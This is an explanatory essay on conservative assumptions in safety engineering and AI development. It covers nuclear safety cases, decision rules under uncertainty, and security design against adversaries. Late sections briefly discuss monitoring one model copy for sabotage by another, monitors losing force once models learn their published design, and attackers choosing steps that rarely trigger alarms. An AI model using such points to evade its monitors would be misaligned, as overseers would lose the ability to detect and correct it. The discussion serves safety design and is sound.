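# Conservative assumptions in AI safety: why designers plan for cases they expect not to happen

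## What a conservative assumption is

In safety engineering, a conservative assumption is one that is deliberately more pessimistic than what the designer believes. A bridge designer plans for heavier traffic than anyone forecasts, and a nuclear plant analyst plans for a bigger leak. Some AI developers now work the same way. In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had designed for models that can seriously help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, although it had not established that Claude Opus 4 could.

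Making a conservative assumption seems strange at first, because engineers usually want true premises and here they spend money based on one they think may well be false. To judge whether that is sensible, a reader needs some vocabulary and then an account of what people do when they reason from something they do not believe.

### The vocabulary

The most careful definitions come from the nuclear industry. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) is a guide that British nuclear operators wrote for their own analysts. (A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) The guide calls an analysis conservative when its models, data and assumptions should give a result on the safe side of the best estimate. In its example, the best estimate of a worker's radiation dose in an accident is 15 millisieverts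 (mSv), and the conservatively assessed dose is 60. This difference can change what the operator has to do. Elsewhere the Forum uses 20 mSv to a worker as an example of the threshold above which a fault needs a full formal study of the plant's defences, and only the conservative figure would trigger that study.

The best estimate is the value the designer thinks most accurate, with nothing added for safety. It could be the mean (the ordinary average), the median (the value with half the cases above it and half below) or the mode (the single most likely value), and for lopsided quantities these differ widely. Suppose the possible doses follow a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values. The Safety Case Forum expects such curves in dose calculations because analysts multiply several uncertain quantities together. If the mean is 15 mSv and the natural logarithm of the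 dose has a standard deviation of 1, the median is about 9 mSv and the mode only a little over 3 mSv. An analyst could honestly offer any of these as the best estimate. The conservative figure of 60 mSv would sit near the 97th percentile, so about three such accidents in a hundred would give a higher dose.

If the analyst is less sure, so that the median stays at 9 but the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the mean climbs to 28 and the mode, the most likely value, drops below 1. The Forum prefers the mean because it moves towards the danger as uncertainty grows, while the mode moves away from it.

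A worst case is the most extreme credible case, so it goes beyond most conservative assumptions, and how far beyond depends on the tail of the distribution. In the Forum's figures for 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste, alpha activity averaged 0.3 gigabecquerels per consignment. Ninety-nine percent of consignments fell below 3.4 gigabecquerels, and the highest reached 29. Compared with the average, planning for 3.4 is conservative by a factor of eleven and planning for 29 by a factor of nearly a hundred, yet the next consignment might still exceed 29. With tails like this a maximum means very little, and the British regulator's principles, as the Forum reads them, call for conservative consequences rather than worst-case ones.

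A bounding case is one severe case that an analyst studies in place of the many milder ones it covers. For example, an analyst assessing a store of sealed radioactive sources of different strengths can treat every source as if it were as strong as the strongest and do the calculation once. The operator may know the strength of each source exactly, so the assumption need not reflect any uncertainty. Analysts use it for convenience, knowing that it is false for nearly all the sources. The Forum recommends the method as long as it does not lead to burdensome precautions for the weak sources.

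The safety margin is the distance between the load or danger expected and the one the design can withstand. People easily confuse it with conservatism because one can substitute for the other. If the limit for the accident above were 100 mSv, an analyst who assumed a dose of 60 would report a margin of 40, and an analyst who assumed 15 would report 85. The plant is the same in both reports, but the first has 45 mSv of caution inside its assumption, where a later reader may miss it. The Forum advises analysts to state such caution openly as a margin. Hidden caution can also be counted more than once, because analysts sometimes cite the same conservatism in answer to one new problem after another, until none of it is left.

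Some conservative assumptions answer a yes-or-no question rather than set a value on a scale. The Forum describes a store of old waste drums with hardly any paperwork. Staff think the drums hold uranium, and a sample from one that leaked contained uranium and no plutonium. Yet a monitor reads plutonium in all of them, including the one that leaked. The monitor is known to have difficulty screening out uranium-238, which may explain the readings. The difference matters because a gram of plutonium gives roughly the same internal dose as a million grams of uranium. The Forum advises that analysts may well be able to justify treating the leaking drum as uranium, but that the only defensible course for the others is probably to accept the plutonium readings. Assumptions about AI models are often yes-or-no too, such as that a model can help make a weapon, or that it is misaligned, meaning that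 it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### Reasoning from a premise one does not believe

An analyst who plans for plutonium may believe the drums hold uranium. The American philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of how this can be reasonable. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), he argued that people base their plans on what they accept as well as what they believe. To accept a proposition is to take it for granted when making a particular decision.

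His example is a man deciding whether to do a large building project all at once or in two parts. He is unsure whether he can afford the whole project, because each subcontractor can give him only a range of costs. So he takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, and asks whether he could pay the total. He would reason differently if someone offered him a bet on the total, with the prize going to the closest guess. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three subcontractors each quote a range of £80,000 to £120,000. He would plan for £360,000 but bet on something near £300,000, because three jobs seldom all cost the maximum.

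The builder is not contradicting himself, because he believes one figure and accepts the other. On Bratman's view, as Lennertz (2022) describes it in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, people hold a belief across contexts, it aims at the truth, they cannot normally adopt it at will, and it ought to fit with everything else they believe. Acceptance can differ in each of these ways. The builder chooses the high figure for a practical reason and for one decision, and he need not make it consistent with the figure he would bet on. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, adds that belief comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. For example, a judge may strongly suspect that a defendant is guilty but still find him not guilty because the proof falls short.

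The British philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who developed a similar distinction, gave the example of a lawyer who accepts that a client is innocent while believing or strongly suspecting that the client is guilty. The lawyer does this because of their professional role, not out of caution in the engineer's sense. A physicist who uses Newton's laws to work out where a shell will land, knowing that relativity has superseded them, accepts a falsehood because it makes the calculation easier. A conservative assumption is therefore one kind of acceptance, which people adopt because it is on the safe side.

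Making a conservative assumption can mean adding a premise or leaving one out. Lynch reports another of Bratman's cases, in which a driver on a narrow winding road adds the premise that a car is coming at each blind turn, though he thinks it unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's case of leaving a premise out, in which someone about to climb a ladder believes it is stable but will not accept that it is until they have checked. McKaughan and Elliott (2015), in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*, borrow a harsher example from the philosopher Keith Frankish. A man believes the gun in his drawer is unloaded, and someone offers him a small sum to point it at a person he loves and pull the trigger. He may reasonably decline to rely on that belief.

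An AI developer can assume that a model is hostile, or can simply not rely on it being friendly. Both approaches may lead to much the same safeguards, but the second is easier to defend because the developer doesn't have to claim that the model is hostile, which critics could call far-fetched.

In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri argues that the building project involves only beliefs and aims, with no separate mental state of acceptance. The builder believes that top-of-range costs are unlikely but possible and that they would ruin him, and he wants to avoid ruin. That is enough to explain what he does. Paglieri thinks it is clearer to say that the builder does not want to take the risk than to say he "accepts" that costs will soar.

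The objection is persuasive as an account of one builder's thinking, and engineers can carry on without refuting it. It also shows that a conservative assumption requires at least a belief that the thing could happen, since a builder who thought top-of-range costs impossible would have no reason to plan for them. But the objection fits a person planning alone better than it fits a safety team. A team writes its premise down, and colleagues reason from it for years, often without knowing the fears and probabilities behind it. Those colleagues are working from a premise, and it helps to have a word for what they are doing.

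Because an institution may let practical considerations shape what it accepts, it can be swayed by the wrong ones. *Bratman on institutional agency*, a discussion of his later work, gives the example of an oil company whose profits affect whether it accepts some proposition about climate change. Similarly, an AI company that can assume more danger than it believes there is could also assume less.

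There are limits to what people can accept. Lennertz points out that nobody can plan and act as if gravity did not apply to them, and that a person who keeps switching premises defeats the purpose of having one. He also argues that people can accept probabilities. His example is someone who puts the chance that the lost keys are in the office at between 1 and 5 per cent, but whose partner will help look only if they both proceed on 25 per cent. Agreeing to this can be rational, although Lennertz thinks it usually is not rational to accept a figure outside one's own range. Similarly, a developer who put the chance that a model was dangerous at between 1 and 5 per cent could plan on 5 per cent and stay within that range, but planning as if the danger were certain would go outside it.

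### When the premise escapes

Assuming, believing and predicting are different acts, and Bratman's bet helps tell them apart. A belief is what someone would bet money on. A prediction records that belief, and people judge it by how close it comes to the outcome. They should judge a conservative assumption by whether the design holds up. The assumption itself will usually turn out to be wrong, as when a builder budgets £360,000 and spends £300,000, but that does not make it a failed forecast.

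It is hard to keep assuming something without coming to believe it. People who argue for a position they do not hold tend to move towards it, and a lawyer who spends months arguing that a client is innocent may end up convinced. Some theorists of self-deception would expect the same of anyone who fears a serious mistake. Lynch discusses an example from one of them, Alfred Mele, in which a CIA agent named Gordon is suspected of working for the other side. Wrongly believing him innocent would put his colleagues at serious risk, so on Mele's theory they need less evidence to believe him guilty. Lynch replies that they may think Gordon is probably innocent but treat him as guilty to be safe. Lynch's reading fits the engineer better. But if Mele is right even some of the time, a team that plans year after year for a treacherous model will come to believe the model is treacherous without any new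 evidence.

Conservative assumptions can also end up in calculations that were meant to be realistic. The Safety Case Forum describes an example it calls frequent. To find a worker's yearly risk of death, analysts take each possible accident, multiply the dose by 0.05 deaths per sievert and by the accident's yearly frequency, and add up the results. They use the dose to the most exposed worker, which assumes that every worker is on site for every accident and standing in the worst place. Keeping one post filled round the clock takes about five shift workers, so assuming that each is always on site is enough to overstate a shift worker's risk roughly fivefold. The analysts then compare the total with a criterion that calls for a best estimate. When a comparison of risks mixes conservative and realistic estimates, the largest estimate may be largest only because its assumptions were the most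 conservative.

The public can mistake a conservative assumption for a prediction. If a company says it is treating a model as able to help make a weapon, a newspaper may report that the company thinks the model can. If several years then pass without a disaster, a critic may count the assumption as a failed forecast. McKaughan and Elliott list how scientists should make their attitude to a claim clear, in policy assessments and to the public, as an open question in their field. The Forum advises its own analysts to label each conservative and each optimistic premise in the text, and to consider running a best-estimate analysis beside the conservative one. This is a fair start, and publishing both figures would make a company's position harder to misreport.

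### Safe for which hazard?

An assumption is conservative only relative to a particular hazard. If engineers size a tank's cooling system for the hottest liquid the tank might hold, the system can over-cool the ordinary liquid and cause other problems. In AI, conservative assumptions can conflict even when they are about the same model. If a developer uses one copy of a model to write software and a second copy to check the work for sabotage, the safe assumption is that the model is cleverer than it looks when it writes and less clever than it looks when it checks. The developer cannot consistently believe both, but can accept each one in its own part of the analysis, as long as the same step of a calculation doesn't rely on both.

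Making an estimate more pessimistic does not always account for the hazard. The Safety Case Forum warns of cliff-edge effects, where a small change in conditions causes a different kind of accident. For example, a liquid at the top of its range of radioactivity may heat itself. An analyst who assumed average radioactivity and multiplied the resulting dose by a cautious factor would miss every accident that begins with this heating.

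### What it is not

Someone who makes a conservative assumption may fully expect things to go well, as the builder does when he names £300,000. This differs from pessimism, because a pessimist believes that things will go badly and would bet accordingly.

The precautionary principle is a policy rule about when to act. Under its best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental harm. A conservative assumption is an input to an analysis, which can find an activity acceptable or unacceptable. Often the analysis supports going ahead. For example, if a plant meets its limits even with an assumed dose of 60 mSv, the operator can run it without settling whether the true figure is 15 mSv.

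*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses "worst-case AI safety" in a different sense, for technical work to prevent outcomes with vast amounts of suffering, which might result, for example, from threats and escalating conflicts between powerful AI systems. That is a choice about which outcomes matter most, and it is independent of how conservative the assumptions are. Someone could work on preventing these outcomes using best estimates throughout, or use highly conservative assumptions to prevent a minor nuisance.

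Defenders of conservative assumptions make four arguments. If one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, it makes sense to err toward the less harmful one. When an opponent may be searching for the weak point, average conditions are a poor guide to what will happen. A method that works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones. And a simple, pessimistic assumption is often easier to check than a realistic one.

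## When mistakes in one direction cost far more

Building a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary wastes the money spent on it, but leaving out one that was needed may mean losing the whole plant. A safeguard is therefore worth building, even against an unlikely danger, if it costs less than the value of the plant multiplied by the probability that the safeguard will save it.

### Whether to build

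Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss the safeguard would avert, and C the cost of the safeguard. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the designer pays C and still expects to lose (1 − e) × p × L. So building is cheaper on average when

p × e × L > C.

Suppose there is a 2% chance (p) of a danger that would cause £1,000 million of harm (L), and a £4 million safeguard (C) would prevent half of that harm (e = 0.5). Without the safeguard, the average cost is £20 million. With it, the average cost is £14 million, made up of £4 million for the safeguard and £10 million for the harm it fails to prevent. The safeguard is worth building if the probability of the danger is above C / (e × L), which is 4/500, or 0.8%. The designer should therefore build it even while thinking it 98% likely that the danger is absent and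 the money will achieve nothing.

Weather forecasters use the same sum. In *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015) give the example of a 10% chance of rain. People should act on it if protection costs less than a tenth of the loss the rain would cause. (They assume that protection averts the whole loss, so e is 1.) They add that the forecast has to be reliable, meaning that it rains on about 10% of the days when the forecast is 10%. A weather service can check this against its records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so an AI developer's p rests on much weaker evidence than a forecaster's.

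The argument depends on five premises, and a critic can reject any of them. First, p must be above the break-even point. Someone who puts it at 0.1% can accept the other premises and still refuse to pay for the safeguard. Second, the safeguard must be effective enough. If it averted only 5% of the loss, the break-even probability would rise to 8% and the designer should save the money. Third, costs and losses must be measured on one scale, which is awkward when the costs are in pounds and the losses are in lives. Fourth, the safeguard must not cause serious harm of its own. Fifth, the designer must be willing to decide by average outcomes, although someone especially averse to large losses would build the safeguard at an even lower probability.

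People sometimes conclude too much from this calculation. Colleagues who are told only to "assume the danger is real" will make the right decision about a safeguard that costs 4. But they would also pay up to 500 for the same protection, when a 2% chance of danger justifies paying only 10, so they could overspend fiftyfold. They might also skip a worthwhile test. A perfect test would let the designer build the safeguard only if the danger was real, which would cut the average cost from 14 to about 10, so the test would be worth nearly as much as the safeguard costs.

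Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies this reasoning to AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones cautions that the figure depends on how effective the spending is. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, the same calculation would justify little more than half a percent of GDP a year. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. Quality Digest reports his comparison with Covid. The United States gave up around 4% of GDP in response to that disease, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. This is evidence of what a country will pay in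 a crisis, but Jones leaves open whether it was the right amount.

### How much to build

Often a designer has already decided to protect against something and must choose how much protection to provide, such as how high to build a flood wall. Suppose each unit of protection beyond what the load turns out to require costs a, and each unit of shortfall costs b. The best design level is the b/(a + b) quantile of the load, meaning the load has a probability of b/(a + b) of staying below it. If a unit of shortfall costs nineteen times as much as a unit of excess, b/(a + b) is 19/20, and the designer should build to the 95th percentile.

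To see why, imagine raising the wall one centimetre at a time. Let F(x) be the probability that the water stays below the present height x. The next centimetre is useless with probability F(x), which costs a, and useful with probability 1 − F(x), which saves b. It is worth adding as long as

b × (1 − F(x)) > a × F(x).

As the wall rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows until they are equal at F(x) = b/(a + b). With b = 19a, the builder stops when the chance of needing the next centimetre has fallen to 5%. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues treat the problem as a continuum of yes-or-no decisions, one for each unit of protection, which makes the 5% a break-even probability like the 0.8% above.

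The same rule can favour providing less than one expects to need. Business researchers study this kind of decision as the newsvendor problem, and *Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024) gives the solution in the same form, as the cost of ordering one too few divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of ordering one too many. Suppose a newsvendor buys papers at 80p, sells them at £1 and throws away what is left. Ordering one too few loses 20p and ordering one too many loses 80p, so the newsvendor should stock only to the 20th percentile of demand. The best single estimate of demand also depends on the cost of errors. According to *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020), it is the mean when the cost of an error grows with its square, and the median when errors cost the same per unit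 in both directions.

The cost ratio and the uncertainty in the load affect how conservative the result is. For example, the load that some shielding must handle might be the earlier accident dose, which follows a log-normal curve with a mean of 15 mSv and a median of about 9 mSv.

| Cost of a shortfall, compared with an excess | Percentile to design for | Dose to design for |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50th | 9 mSv |
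| 4 times | 80th | 21 mSv |
| 19 times | 95th | 47 mSv |
| 99 times | 99th | 93 mSv |
| 999 times | 99.9th | 200 mSv |

A nuclear analyst who assumes 60 mSv for this accident is acting as if underestimating the dose were about 33 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. That may be reasonable, and stating the ratio gives colleagues a specific figure to debate. If the analyst knew less, so that the standard deviation of the logarithm of the dose rose from 1 to 1.5 around the same median, the 95th percentile would rise from 47 mSv to 107 mSv.

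The break-even and quantile results both follow from ordinary expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and do not require any special preference for safety. They justify a conservative design level, but not designing for the worst case. The log-normal curve has no highest value, so however large the ratio in the table, the designer would still stop at some level and accept the remaining risk.

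The quantile rule assumes that losses grow in proportion to the shortfall. If a flood one centimetre too high would destroy the whole wall, the builder should instead keep raising the wall until the chance that the next centimetre would prevent the loss, multiplied by the entire loss, falls to the cost of that centimetre. The method is the same, but the resulting height can be quite different.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

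All of these calculations need a probability, and for a new technology there may be none that anyone trusts. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they cannot. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI may be an example. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within fifty years and sees no good basis for answering 10% rather than 60%.

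Sometimes a range of probabilities is enough to make a decision. If everyone agrees that p lies between 1% and 5%, a safeguard with a break-even probability of 0.8% is worth building anywhere in that range. Sunstein's example is a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators can adopt it without estimating how likely each figure in that range is. The range alone doesn't settle the decision when it runs from below the break-even point to above it.

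One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. In the example above, this would put the chance of danger at 50%, more than sixty times the break-even figure, and would support very expensive safeguards without any evidence. Sunstein calls this principle essentially arbitrary.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for making decisions without probabilities. Under this rule, now usually called maximin, the designer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Wald thought the rule was generally reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

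*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) proposes a less drastic rule. It starts from Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A winning bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this. Preferring urn A for a bet on black implies that urn B has fewer than 50 black balls, and preferring it for a bet on red implies that urn B has fewer than 50 red ones. Both can't be true, because urn B holds 100 balls.

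Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have a set of probabilities in mind for urn B and judge each bet by its lowest expected value over the set. A person who thinks that urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls would value either bet on it at $40, compared with $50 for a bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition is that a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either one. This makes sense for urn B, because tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

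If the set contains a single probability, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. If it contains every possible probability, the rule is the same as maximin. For sets between these extremes, the three rules can each lead to a different choice. Suppose a developer can release a model as it is, release it with the safeguard from the first example, or cancel it at a cost of 100. The developer's best estimate is that the danger has a 0.5% chance of being real, but anything from 0.1% to 5% seems defensible.

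| Option | Danger absent | Danger real | Expected value at 0.5% | Lowest expected value, 0.1% to 5% | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 0 | −1,000 | −5 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Release with safeguard | −4 | −504 | −6.5 | −29 | −504 |
| Cancel | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

A developer who goes by the best estimate releases the model as it is, one who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler adds the safeguard, and one who follows maximin cancels. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describes two other rules. Leonid Hurwicz suggested weighting each option's best and worst outcomes by a coefficient of optimism. With a weight of 0.9 on the best outcome, the developer would add the safeguard. Leonard Savage suggested minimising the largest possible regret, which is the gap between the outcome one gets and the best outcome possible in the same circumstances. The largest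 regret is 900 for releasing the model as it is, 404 for adding the safeguard and 100 for cancelling, so the developer would cancel.

The Gilboa and Schmeidler rule looks like the most useful of these for safety work, because it lets a team be cautious about what it doesn't know while still using what it does know. But the decision depends on the highest probability of danger in the range. If the developer could not rule out a 20% chance of danger, the safeguard's lowest expected value would drop to −104, and cancelling would become the best choice under the rule. The theorem shows that certain preferences imply a set of probabilities, but it doesn't help a team decide which probabilities belong in the set, which is most of the problem with a new kind of AI model.

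### Objections to maximin

The economist John Harsanyi made the classic case against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the New Yorker must turn it down, however safe the flight and however good the job, just as anyone following the rule could never cross a street.

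Harsanyi objects that under maximin a remote possibility determines the decision, however remote it is. The developer in the table, for example, would accept a loss of 100 by cancelling even if the chance of danger were one in a million, when the expected loss from releasing the model as it is would be 0.001. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argues that maximising expected value does about as well in those cases, and that whenever the two rules differ substantially, maximin gives the wrong choice.

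Maximin's defenders can reply that the rule is meant for cases where there are no probabilities to go on, and Harsanyi's traveller knows that crashes are rare. Sunstein makes the same point against the related charge that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. This works as a defence of the rule in principle, but it leaves few cases where maximin applies. Sunstein himself thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is pretty rare, and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. They can then use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which largely avoids Harsanyi's objection because a danger that nobody reputable puts above one in a million hardly affects the decision.

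In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He calls this "a cheap trick to justify what you already believe" and gives four reasons why it leads to bad decisions. It leaves out half of the costs and benefits, and it unfairly requires anyone proposing an action to prove that a nightmare is impossible. It can also support any position or its opposite, and it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine.

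These objections are strong against treating a danger as certain but much weaker against the break-even sum, which counts the cost of the safeguard and weights the danger by its probability. His point about ignorance also applies to AI. Uncertainty raises the top of the range, so a developer who has tested a model badly can end up with a stronger case for expensive safeguards than one who has tested it well. That is defensible as a temporary measure, but only if the developer then does the testing.

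Sunstein offers a limited defence of maximin. He builds on Rawls, who thought the rule suited situations where people cannot assign probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, and could face unbearably bad outcomes under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions, adding that the threat must be realistic. In his example, option A leads to either receiving $100 or getting shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds.

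The advice may seem trivial, since nobody needs a theory to give up $50 rather than risk being shot. Sunstein takes this objection seriously because real precautions usually require larger sacrifices, and he says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money and health. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. If one option could bring 10 or −5 and another could bring 15 or −6, maximin favours the first, but whether that is wise depends on what the numbers stand for. Avoiding the step from −5 to −6 makes sense if it is a matter of life and death, but not if it is a minor annoyance and 15 is much better than 10.

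Sunstein also points out that a society following maximin, if it faced many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, might spend all its money on the first few and have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible hazard with a 90% chance of happening. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he concluded that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. Even so, he ends the 2024 essay by saying that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

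### When both options could end in catastrophe

In the examples so far, too much caution has cost money, but it can also lead to another disaster. Schneier gives the example of flights near the ash cloud from an Icelandic volcano. Planes may crash if they fly, but grounding them may mean that patients die waiting for donated organs. Sunstein had made a similar complaint in *The Paralyzing Principle*, which the Cato Institute published in 2002. He argued that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

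The break-even sum can handle this if the designer adds a term. Let q be the chance that the safeguard itself causes a catastrophe, and M the size of that loss. Building now makes sense when

p × e × L > C + q × M.

In the first example, the left side was 10 and C was 4. If M is also 1,000, q has to be below 0.6%. Anyone who had trouble estimating p would find it hard to show that q is that low. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe as large as the one it prevents, so q barely matters there and the original argument still holds. But q matters a great deal for proposals to delay advanced AI altogether.

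In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for someone with a fatal heart condition. The operation could kill the patient, but so could delaying it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

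In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%. That threshold depends on the assumed 1,400 years. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. The model also includes only people already alive, so human extinction counts as no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from their point of view if the delays made extinction less likely.

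When Bostrom allows for a later launch, the best time to launch depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. In a simplified version of his model, people have 40 years of life left on average, so each has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, a gain of 10%. The gains shrink as the risk falls, and after about nine years, with the risk near 20%, they drop below 2.5%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years. It is short when safety research is very fast, and also when it is very slow, because waiting then does too little to reduce the risk. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm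 than good.

Others weigh the same dangers very differently. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

Maximin cannot settle this disagreement. Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence would still face other threats to human survival, so the worst outcome of either course is that everyone dies, and maximin ranks the two equally. Each side can also claim to be the conservative one, because each is guarding against mass death. To choose between them, people have to estimate, at least roughly, how quickly a delay would reduce the risk from AI, and decide how much the lives of people not yet born should count.

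## When an opponent may be looking for the weak point

The calculations so far treat danger as a matter of chance, like a flood, which a builder can plan for using records of how high the river rises. But a burglar chooses where to break in. He will look for the weakest door or window, such as one left open, so the average strength of the doors and windows is of little use to the owner.

### Chance and search

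Suppose a payment system mishandles one possible input in a billion. If it receives 10,000 ordinary payments a day, it will go wrong about once every 270 years, and a tester who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. An attacker with a copy of the software who tries 10,000 inputs a second will find a bad one in about 28 hours on average. The attacker can then send that input repeatedly, so the failure rate rises from one in a billion to nearly every attempt.

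An attacker who understands the system can do much better than random guessing. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program that takes a one-kilobyte input, which can have about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different values. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these made the program misbehave, a computer that received a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who knew how the program worked might still construct one.

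Heavy use can also expose rare flaws. A flaw that affects one request in a billion will appear about once a day in a service that handles a billion requests a day. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes for OpenAI that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, however much the developer tests the models beforehand. An attacker, however, chooses when to exploit a flaw and whom to target, instead of leaving both to chance.

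Defenders can search for flaws too, usually with far more people. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), showed why this may not be enough. He imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times as much testing.) He suggested that a single change to the programmers' tools might remove half of the serious bugs at once, or that designers might make the security-critical part small enough to check completely.

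Some security engineers think the attacker's advantage is overstated. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders win when an attack costs more than it brings in, so they don't have to make a system invulnerable. Monitoring helps because many attacks take several steps. If an intruder needs ten steps, and each has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But that figure holds only if 20% is the rate for the steps an intruder would choose. If the intruder can find steps that set off the alarm only 2% of the time, the chance rises to 82%.

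### Rules for designing against an opponent

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing a cipher.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon put the assumption more briefly in 1949: the enemy knows the system. He called this pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, since people should expect an enemy to eventually learn how their system works. So a conservative assumption can be false when designers adopt it and become true while the system is still in use.

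The assumption quickly exposes a weak cipher. A cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places has only 25 useful keys, and anyone who knows the method can try them all in minutes. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. At a trillion guesses a second, an enemy who knew every detail except the key would need about five billion billion years on average to find it.

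Developers who monitor AI models have a similar choice. Researchers publish how their monitors work, and models learn from published text. A monitor that works only while the model has no information about it is like a cipher that depends on a secret method.

Shannon's enemy knows the system but is outside it. Many network designers now assume that the enemy is already inside, a rule that security staff call "assume breach". Companies used to put a strong barrier around the office network and trust whatever was within it, so an intruder who got past the barrier could move around freely. In its 2020 guide to "zero trust" security, SP 800-207, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells organisations to assume that an attacker is present and not to trust a user or machine merely because of its place on the network. The system checks each request and grants only the access that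 the task requires.

The rule is barely conservative for a large organisation. If each of 3,000 employees has a one in a thousand chance of having their account stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 95%. Any particular account is almost certainly safe, so the rule is very conservative about each one. An AI developer who applied the rule to models would limit each model to the permissions its task needed, even if the model had always behaved well.

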